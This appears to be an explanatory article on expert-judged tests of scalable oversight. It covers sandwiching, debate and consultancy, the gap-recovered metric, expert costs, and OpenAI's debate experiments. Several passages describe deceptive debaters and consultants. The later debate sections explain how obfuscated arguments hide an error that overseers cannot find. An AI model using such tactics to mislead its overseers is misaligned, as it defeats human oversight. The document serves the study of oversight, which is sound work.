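# The limits of expert-judged tests of AI oversight

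## What is an expert-judged test of oversight?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where they may know or do more than their supervisors. Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 for a narrower problem, how to train a model well with limited human attention, and the present sense dates from 2022. Researchers have since proposed oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for a person or a weaker model to question, check or judge a stronger model. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using one in production. The evidence on whether they work with real people therefore comes from experiments.

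An expert-judged test of oversight is an experiment in which non-experts use a protocol to supervise a model on a task whose answers they could not check alone. Specialists in the subject then judge whether the non-experts got it right, or the experimenters check against answers that specialists wrote earlier.

The tests use experts because of a measurement problem that Irving and Askell (2019) describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A protocol is worth having where no other source of truth exists, since a model could be trained directly on a source of truth. But without one, nobody can measure whether the protocol produced the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore began with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. In their prototype, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, with one of them lying. The judge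 saw only the rectangles that the players drew over the hidden image and, at the end, a single pixel from each player. The honest player usually won in informal play, and anyone could confirm this by looking at the photograph afterwards. In later tests, too, the supervisor lacks knowledge that someone else in the experiment has.

### Cotra's proposal

Photographs of pets are far from the work that people want AI to do. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed using language models and useful tasks instead. Her example was medical advice. GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI, had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that Cotra thought it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default, however, it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. Users therefore got worse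 advice than the model could give, and those who knew little medicine were badly placed to tell whether that gap had closed.

Cotra wanted researchers to work on gaps of this sort in fuzzy tasks, which have no mechanical check of success. Examples include giving health advice, summarising and writing stories. She contrasts fuzzy tasks with the board game Go. The program AlphaGoZero makes moves that top players might not even recognise as good, but its training needs no human judgment because the rules decide who won.

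Her formula, which she called sandwiching, places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Researchers then look for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For programming, they would first fine-tune a model on demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match its performance using only people who cannot code. For economics or physics, the weaker group would know very little about the field. For translation between English and French, it would be people fluent in one language who barely know the other, perhaps with a dictionary.

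In all of these tests, the experts work first, and their work produces a reference model that the non-experts try to match. The experts' knowledge must not get into the tools that help the non-experts, or the test shows only that experts are useful. Cotra proposed the tests as practice for supervising models more capable than any human, though critics dispute how much of this practice would carry over to such models.

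### Roles and loops

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles. Nobody had yet run such a test. The non-expert participants understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to check the model's work. The model has most or all of what they lack but can't be counted on to use it. The expert evaluators have everything they need to oversee the task, and their verdict is the standard for judging the other two.

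Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few worked examples in the prompt, gets it to perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. A model can be misaligned by this definition without any tendency to deceive.

The test has two loops. In the inner loop of the medical example, people without clinical training try to get dependable advice from a model. They might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that are consistent and coherently reasoned. They may use any tool or technique that doesn't involve help from experts, so they can't consult doctors or anything experts have already written, such as a medical textbook. The inner loop ends when the non-experts believe the advice is good. Clinicians examine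 the advice only after that, in the outer loop, and compare it with what a model produces under their own careful supervision.

In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol based on the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again. After enough rounds, they should be able to say whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such protocols fail and how much harm the failures would do.

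The inner loop ends when the non-experts judge that they are done, because the future supervisors of more capable models will have only their own judgment to rely on. Bowman and colleagues want a protocol that succeeds on the first attempt, without correction from the outer loop, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, so a good average score is not enough. The design is meant to expose failures in which participants end up confident but wrong. The team acknowledged that its 2022 experiment bent the rule against outer-loop correction by showing participants the correct answer after each question.

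### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching specifies who knows what, but not how the non-experts use the model. In the simplest protocol, the participant has an ordinary chat with the model, asking questions and probing its answers before deciding.

In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Irving and Askell describe debate as a zero-sum game whose promise depends on the hypothesis that the most convincing play results in true and useful answers. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right to raters who cannot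 tell true from false.

In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both open and assigned consultancy, and they regard the chat protocol of 2022 as close to the open kind. The two are easy to confuse, but their scores are not comparable, because an assigned consultant is right half the time however much it knows, while one that picks its own side is right as often as its ability allows. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge.

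### Four jobs for experts

The word "expert" covers four different jobs in these tests, and the cost and the likely errors depend on which job is in play.

The clinicians in the medical example read what the non-experts and the model produced and judge whether it is good. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning by language models, shows what this job involves, although it is not a sandwiching experiment. Four planners with military education credentials independently graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Those 26 items therefore have no majority verdict to serve as a reference.

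Experts can also write reference labels, the answers that a test counts as correct. They write the labels once, in advance, and researchers can then use them to score any number of attempts. The questions in the 2022 experiment came from two datasets with such labels: MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams up to professional level, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. On QuALITY, the experts are people who have time to read the story. Michael and colleagues used QuALITY questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and that most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong.

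When a task is too open for a single right answer, experts can write a grading rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and someone with less knowledge can check answers against it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A non-expert user answers a series of simple questions about a website they want, a model writes the specification, and the score is the share of the requirements in a target document that the specification satisfies. In the paper's version of sandwiching, the expert evaluator takes no part in producing the specification. In the main experiments, though, language models filled most of the roles that the design gives to people. They drafted the target documents from real websites, one played the user, and another did the grading. The team checked the simulated user against real users and had people score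 some of the finished websites.

The remaining job for experts is to play the capable adviser. In 2019 models could not yet argue in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two specialists debate in front of a lay judge, with one of them lying. They expected suitable people to be hard or expensive to find, and noted that most specialists have practice only in telling the truth. When they tried it informally on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert couldn't see what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. Michael and colleagues used the same arrangement without specialists. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and the debaters counted as experts because they had read a story that the judge had not. In this kind of test,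 the judge's decision is checked against an answer key, not by the experts.

### What the 2022 experiment left out

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways to get a first experiment running. One was to hold the model static, so participants could talk to it but could not inspect it or train it further. This gives up the original aim of producing a model that does the task well on its own, and instead measures how well a person and a model do it together. It also excludes protocols that depend on training, such as the full form of debate, in which the two sides are trained against each other. The team argued that a success under this restriction is nearly as good as one without it, because a reliable way of getting good answers from a model is valuable in itself and the answers could later serve as training data. That seems right, but a failure is harder to interpret, because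 the protocol might have worked with training.

The second relaxation replaced live experts with stored labels, and it gives up more than the first. Bowman and colleagues conceded that without experts they could not easily measure the best performance an expert could get from the model, and that their results applied to unambiguous multiple-choice questions. In her guidelines for a worthwhile project, Cotra had also warned against tasks for which a dataset already demonstrates what people want, because such tasks are probably not fuzzy enough. Stored labels therefore make a test easier to repeat but move it away from the tasks for which she proposed it.

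Kenton and colleagues kept both relaxations and added a third by replacing the non-experts with weaker language models, to cut costs and speed up iteration. This let them run nine tasks of 128 questions each, with roughly five million model calls. Bowman and colleagues had worked with ten people and samples of 100 questions.

### Gap recovered

Accuracy alone does not show how much a protocol helped. A more useful figure is the gap recovered, the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that the protocol closes:

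$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{unaided}}{\text{expert} - \text{unaided}}$$

Suppose non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with the protocol, and experts score 90%. The protocol adds 20 points out of a possible 40, so the gap recovered is one half. A value of zero means the protocol did not help, and one means the non-experts matched the experts. The formula follows one that Burns and colleagues used in 2023, in research without human participants. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and calculated how much this closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the calculation in the same form.

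The expert score is in the denominator, so an error in it changes the result even if the non-experts' scores stay the same. In the example, the fraction of the gap recovered rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 if the experts' true score is 80%, and falls to 0.4 if it is 100%. The same error has a larger effect when the gap is small. If non-experts score 50% alone and 56% with help, and experts score 60%, the protocol recovers 0.6 of the gap. Lowering the expert score by two points raises that to 0.75, and raising it by two points lowers it to 0.5.

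The fraction is not meaningful when the lower group outscores the upper one. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves the fraction blank for one pair of models on the HellaSwag benchmark, where the weak supervisor scored 0.894 and the intended ceiling was 0.891.

Published tests do not always measure the expert score. The expert figures in the 2022 experiment came from earlier publications, and the 90% for MMLU was the score the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of experts would achieve. Any estimate of the gap recovered on MMLU therefore depends on that assumption.

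Headline improvements often measure something other than the share of the gap recovered. Zhou and colleagues report a 54% gain, which is the rise from 0.359 with free-form Gemini 2.5 Pro chat to 0.554, as a percentage of the 0.359 baseline. Measured against the distance from that baseline to a perfect score of 1, the same rise is about 30%. Neither figure shows how the non-experts reached their score. If the model in the first example gets 70% by itself, a participant who accepts every answer without thinking recovers half the gap.

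### Three limits

Expert judgment is scarce and slow, which keeps tests small and puts some subjects out of reach. Each revision of a protocol leads to new outputs that the old verdicts do not cover, so each pass through the outer loop needs new expert judgment. The choice of task can also decide the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but found mixed results on tasks without that advantage. Stored labels reduce the need for new expert judgment, but they limit the choice of task further because researchers can only use tasks with an answer key. Small or insensitive tests can also miss known faults. Irving later commented that the oversight experiments that followed the early work had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect a known problem with debate.

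## What does expert judgment cost, and how much of it does a test need?

The bill for the experts in one test is a product of four quantities plus some overheads:

$$\text{cost} = \text{items} \times \text{experts per item} \times \text{hours per judgment} \times \text{hourly rate} + \text{overheads}$$

An item is one output to be judged, such as a piece of medical advice that a non-expert participant got from a model. Overheads include recruiting and training the experts and settling their disagreements. Researchers choose the number of items and the number of experts per item, but the time each judgment takes depends largely on the task, and the experts' pay rate depends on the labour market. The formula gives the cost of one test of one protocol, and testing a revised protocol adds a new cost.

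### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends mainly on how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose that non-experts who simply chat with a model end up with the right answer 75% of the time, and that a new protocol raises this to 80%. The researchers collect one set of outputs, or arm, under each condition. By convention they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. Each arm then needs this many items:

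$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula gives about 1,090 items per arm, so experts have to judge about 2,180 outputs. Larger effects take far fewer items to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise from 75% to 85% takes about 250 items per arm.

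The table prices both cases before overheads. The 15 minutes per judgment and the $100 an hour are assumptions.

| Rise to detect | Items per arm | Experts per item | Expert hours, both arms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 1,090 | 1 | 545 | $54,500 |
| 75% to 80% | 1,090 | 3 | 1,635 | $163,500 |
| 75% to 85% | 250 | 1 | 125 | $12,500 |
| 75% to 85% | 250 | 3 | 375 | $37,500 |

A test with 100 items per arm, roughly the scale of the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% only if the rise is to at least about 90%.

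Even 1,090 items are too few for an experiment with people, because the formula treats every item as independent. In practice, a few dozen participants produce all the outputs, and a careful participant may be right far more often than a careless one. The standard correction multiplies the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs per participant and *ρ* is the correlation between outputs from the same person. If each participant produces 50 outputs and the correlation is only 0.02, the test needs 1.98 times as many items.

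Mistaken verdicts also increase the number of items a test needs. If experts misjudge one output in ten, in either direction, true rates of 75% and 80% look like 70% and 74%, and each arm needs about 1,970 items. Having three experts judge each item and taking the majority verdict would cut the error rate to about 3% if their mistakes were independent. Each arm would then need only about 1,280 items, but its verdicts would cost $192,000, compared with $98,500 for a single expert on each of the 1,970. In this example, buying more items is cheaper than buying more experts per item, although the extra items also take up more of the participants' time. The reason to pay several experts is that a single verdict per item gives no way to measure how often the experts are wrong.

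Settling disagreements would add about $15,000 if experts deadlocked on about 14% of the 2,180 outputs, as often as the MA-Bench graders did, and a senior expert spent another half-hour on each case.

### What experts charge

Advertised pay for software engineers is close to the assumed $100 an hour. Mercor's *Software Engineer (Bash and Shell Script)*, an undated listing from a company that recruits specialists for AI projects, offers $80 to $90 an hour for evaluating AI agents that use a computer's command line. Surge AI's *Senior Software Engineer*, also undated, offers $100 to $150 or more an hour for work on training environments for coding models. Workers receive these amounts, and a client would normally pay the intermediary more than that.

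METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, hires engineers to attempt timed programming tasks. Its recruiting notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it fastest. For a task that takes eight hours on average, the two bonuses total $1,200. METR also pays candidates it may not hire for an assessment task that can take up to eight hours.

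Expert judgment in medicine can cost much more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists, and some of those tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour, the cheapest test in the table for a five-point rise would cost $272,500 instead of $54,500.

### How long a judgment takes

Fifteen minutes may be enough to judge a short answer against a clear standard. Long, open-ended work takes far longer, and the best record of how long is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business advice in which specialists graded six language models' answers to 413 questions. An oversight test on a fuzzy task would need this kind of grading, although *EuroExec* was not itself an oversight test because no non-experts took part.

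The 47 specialists worked in finance, marketing, business and product management, and they wrote the questions from cases they knew first-hand. One question asks whether a German grocery chain with little room to borrow should expand into Italy. Two specialists in the relevant field graded each response without knowing which model had produced it. Each spent about five hours grading the six responses to a question, and grading took more than 4,000 hours in total, not counting the time spent writing the questions. An automated filter rejected any question that a weaker model could answer too well, and the specialists needed about 30 attempts on average to get a question past it.

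The graders used three instruments:

- a rubric common to all questions, with scores from 1 to 5 for domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and actionability
- a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements, written by the question's author, each of which the grader marked as a hit, a partial hit or a miss
- a ranking of all the responses in order of preference.

A response counted as solving the question if its average rubric score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote ideal answers, which other specialists graded blind alongside the models'. Arnal and colleagues then had a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, judge the models' responses to all 413 questions using the same three instruments.

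| Answers from | Solve rate, all 413 questions | Solve rate, 33 questions | Rubric: experts | Rubric: automated judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 92.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
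| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

On the same 33 questions, the experts scored 92.4% and the best model scored 39.4%. The model's 56.9% is for the full set, so it is not directly comparable with the experts' score. Even on the same questions, the comparison favours the experts, because the people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, and the filter had already removed questions that a model found easy.

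The automated judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but it spread their scores further apart. It overrated the best model and underrated the worst on the rubric, and it gave Mistral Large 27.2% on the checklist where the experts gave 37.8%. The two sets of scores therefore lead to the same conclusion about which model is better, but not about how often a model meets a standard.

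On individual questions, the automated judge agreed with a given expert more than two experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Tau was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert, depending on the instrument, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. They regard the judge's higher agreement as an artefact of its exaggerated scores. That explanation seems incomplete, because Kendall's tau depends only on order, which stretching a scale doesn't change.

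Five hours for six responses is 50 minutes per response. At 50 minutes instead of 15, with two experts per item, the test to detect a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 3,630 expert hours, or about $363,000 at $100 an hour. The EuroExec team may well have paid less per hour, since its contributors received a monthly stipend based on early-career pay in their own countries.

### Getting more from each judgment

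A better design can reduce the number of judgments needed. Arnal and colleagues drew random samples from their questions and found that 100 to 150 were enough to rank the six models by rubric score, far below 1,090 per arm, even though the closest pair differed by only 0.13 points. All the models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancelled out, and a score from 1 to 5 carries more information than a verdict of right or wrong. The estimate is a little optimistic because it rests on the median sample. At 100 questions, the median reached the 1% significance level for every pair, but for the closest pairs about half of such samples would have missed it.

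An oversight test can use graded scores and give both arms the same questions. Differences between participants are harder to remove, because someone who has already worked through a question with one protocol can't approach it as if it were new with another.

Researchers can also choose which items to send to the experts. Unell and colleagues do this to estimate how closely an automated judge agrees with people. Several other language models first score every item, at little cost. The researchers then draw 20 random subsets and keep the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People label only that subset. The method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection, and the largest saving in a medical case was $1,041.67. The same percentage off the $54,500 test would save nearly $18,000, but Unell and colleagues did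 not try the method on comparisons between oversight protocols.

### Where expert time ran short

METR's measurements show what happens when a project needs more expert hours than it can get. METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, so METR has to time professionals doing the tasks. Software scores the attempts automatically, whereas the experts in an oversight test judge the model's output themselves. But METR uses the same kind of scarce labour, and it has published how much it needed.

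Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 timed attempts, or baselines, which took 2,529 hours. At $50 to $100 an hour, this time would cost about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR takes its times from successful attempts, so nearly half of these attempts produced no usable time. Some people gave up on a task when they saw how long it would take and tried to earn speed bonuses on other tasks. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 of the 169 tasks.

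As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, and a smaller share of these had measured human times. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with a measured human time fell from six to five. *HCAST*, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, has the same problem. Only 110 of its 189 tasks have a successful baseline, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) calls task construction and baselining "super expensive", and one of the main authors says there that the team did the least work that would establish a sufficiently robust result.

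Estimates are cheaper than baselines but have their own problems. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task, built by the contributor, that nobody completed successfully under timed conditions. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they reported honestly but is uneasy about the incentive.

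METR's baselines are thin, so its data are much better evidence of the trend in time horizons than of their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Developers often need the level from an oversight test, because they have to know how often a protocol fails when deciding whether to rely on it.

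Longer tasks would cost even more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's minimum rate as $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which would bring the minimum to about $32,000, and some of the attempts would probably fail. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a task.

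By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a further round of METR's evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some are open-ended. One of them required expert judgment of the outputs. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and found none useful.

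### Why money does not quickly buy more experts

In a large occupation, higher pay brings in more people. METR recently raised its rate, according to its recruiting notice, and there are many software engineers who might respond. In a narrow field, training another specialist takes years, so higher pay mostly buys more hours from people who already qualify, and only as many as they can spare from their other work.

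Suppose 20 people are qualified to judge some specialised kind of research, and each will give five hours a month, for a total of 100 hours. The test of a five-point rise that needs the least expert time takes 545 hours, so they would need nearly five and a half months to complete it. The version with three experts per item would take them more than 16 months. Doubling their pay would speed this up only if they had more time to give.

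Sound experimental practice further reduces the number of available experts. A notice on the job site hackajob recruits contractors to attempt open-ended machine-learning research tasks and allows each of them one attempt per task. A second attempt would not show how long the task takes a newcomer, so each additional measurement of a task requires another qualified person. The notice asks for practical experience in areas such as training language models from scratch, which few people have. In an oversight test, experts who helped to design the protocol are poor choices to judge its results, and those who have seen answers from one arm may recognise which arm later answers come from.

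Someone must also check that new recruits really are experts. METR uses a paid assessment task, and the EuroExec team used CVs and individual interviews. If the organisers lack expertise in the field, they need an existing specialist to do the vetting, which uses some of the expert time they were trying to buy.

A large pool of experts can still have too few in a particular field. EuroExec had 47 specialists, but only 12 covered product management, the subject of 141 questions. At ten hours per question, each of those 12 would have had about 118 hours of grading, compared with 74 for each finance specialist. Arnal and colleagues also expect to lose access to their experts over time. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so the team would have to repeat the full study to compare newer models fairly.

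### Are these sums small beside the cost of training?

A company that trains frontier models could object that it spends far more on development than any of these tests would cost. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million developing its model Thomson, including staff, computing and payments to domain experts. The final training run for the larger version cost under $450,000. The $54,500 test would cost about 12% as much as that run and 0.14% of the total. The $363,000 test, based on EuroExec's grading times, would cost about 81% as much as the run and 0.9% of the total.

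The total is the better comparison, because the cost of the final run leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Against the total, the objection holds for a single test. It should hold more strongly for companies that train models from scratch, since Thomson started from an existing open-weight model and its budget excludes the cost of training that model. Ten rounds at the higher price would cost $3.6 million, or 9% of Thomson's budget, which is no longer trivial for a developer of that size. A university group without such a budget might struggle to pay for even one round.

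However, the objection doesn't address how long the test would take. Chen and colleagues developed Thomson in three months, counting from their first experiments with the open-weight model. The panel of 20 specialists would need almost twice as long to finish the cheapest test of a five-point rise, and by then the developer could have a newer model to test.

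## Why does refining an oversight method cost more than testing one?

The prices above cover one test of one finished protocol. New protocols tend to fail at first, and each repair requires another round of judgments. Because researchers choose repairs based on earlier results, they also need fresh evidence that the improvement isn't just luck.

### Crowd workers, then better judges

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-documented case of repeated refinement, OpenAI's work on debate in the second half of 2019. People played every role, with debaters who understood the question standing in for highly capable AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

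In the first design, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline to beat was the workers' accuracy before reading anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the correct or the incorrect answer.

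Good data was hard to get this way because even workers screened for ability rushed through the tasks. The team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Although these judges were very able and motivated and spent about an hour on the task, the debates still did not work reliably. The extra judging time made this failure easier to interpret. When hurried judges do badly, either the judges or the protocol may be at fault, but when careful judges also do badly, the protocol is the more likely cause.

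### A target that is quick to measure

Barnes and colleagues then gave up on beating a baseline and set a fixed target. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The honest side has a systematic advantage in theoretical models of debate, and the team wanted to see that advantage in practice. They also chose the target because they could measure it much faster than they could run a statistical comparison, which let them revise the protocol sooner.

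Testing whether a protocol meets a target is much quicker than detecting a small improvement. If judges are right in 60% of debates, the chance that they get nine or more right out of ten is under 5%, so ten debates will usually show that the protocol misses the target. Showing that a protocol meets the target takes more debates, but 29 correct verdicts in a row are enough to rule out a true rate of 90% or less at the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 2,180 outputs.

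The team also did most of its testing internally, without outside pools of judges and debaters, because the protocol still had many faults that were easy to find. It ran some debates and looked for a failure. When it found one, it described the problem as precisely as it could, designed a new rule to address it, and worked out how people could follow the rule in practice. If the debates seemed to work, the team planned to try harder to break them by using more difficult questions or offering a bounty to anyone who succeeded.

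The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team already knew the answers, so it could see immediately whether the right debater had won. On a fuzzy task, experts would have had to judge the outputs of every round.

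### Repairs that exposed further faults

The free-text debates failed because the dishonest debater could evade questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or answering with another question. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what that meant and added an unrelated challenge. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had dealt with, and the debaters often just repeated their best points.

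The team introduced recursion to pin the dishonest debater down. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed objection then becomes the whole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In the team's toy example, one debater claims there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says eight. They next disagree about whether there are five or four up to 10, and then about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge only has to settle the last disagreement.

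Recursion exposed a problem with ambiguous terms. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The debater could choose the meaning that suited the claim under attack, and a judge who saw only that claim would not notice the switch. The honest debater often could not explain the switch within the 250 characters allowed for an argument.

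The next repair was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would come under attack. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater can attack whichever claim that answer makes false, and if they don't, it can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team needed a substitute. In one version, the players went back to the earlier point, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. In another, which the team had not yet tried, each debater had a partner who left the room and later answered the same question without having seen what followed. Cross-examination also has a theoretical advantage. In a mathematical model where the judge is a simple program and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate gives correct answers for PSPACE,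 the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which theorists believe is a larger class.

The debaters also needed a way to decide which disagreement to pursue. In an April 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes described a rule that let a debater choose in return for a small deduction from their score. An honest debater who knows where the error is can recover the lost points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument finds no error and loses points with each attempt.

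Each of these rules changed what the debaters wrote and what the judges read, so the team had to run more debates after every fix.

### Arguments that neither side can check

All these repairs rely on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes found a case where this failed when she argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

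A dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. An honest debater who can always tell which half contains the error will find it in ten rounds of halving, but one who has to guess each time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

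The judge can't simply reject arguments that look confusing. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something suspicious in an argument about mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. She thought the team's rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the problem of focusing on the right claim, but that obfuscated arguments needed a completely different approach. Such arguments made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of recursive debate to mitigate the problem.

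Barnes said in the interview that the team had not robustly shown that people could win debates with obfuscated arguments. It had made some up, looked them over, and judged that someone who practised would become good at using them. So after more than a year of refinement, the team had a plausible reason why debate might fail but had not measured how often it would.

Measuring that would have required practised players on both sides. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a notice from 2020, asked for volunteers to play the dishonest side and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The honest debaters would ideally give at least five hours a week for at least two months, a minimum of about 43 hours and $1,300 each. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot because she expected it to reveal holes in the experiment's rules that had nothing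 to do with debate itself. The team would fix those before adding more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins.

### How feedback uses up a test

Refining a method requires new judgments, and it also creates a statistical problem that would exist even if those judgments were free. A version's score on a set of questions depends partly on luck, so when researchers keep the version that scored best, its score tends to overstate how well it works.

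Suppose a team tries ten protocols that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%, and scores each on its own 100 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in each score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The best protocol is therefore expected to look about 6.7 points better than it is, with a score near 82%. The team would seem to have made good progress when it had made none. With two protocols the expected exaggeration is 2.4 points, and with twenty it is 8.1.

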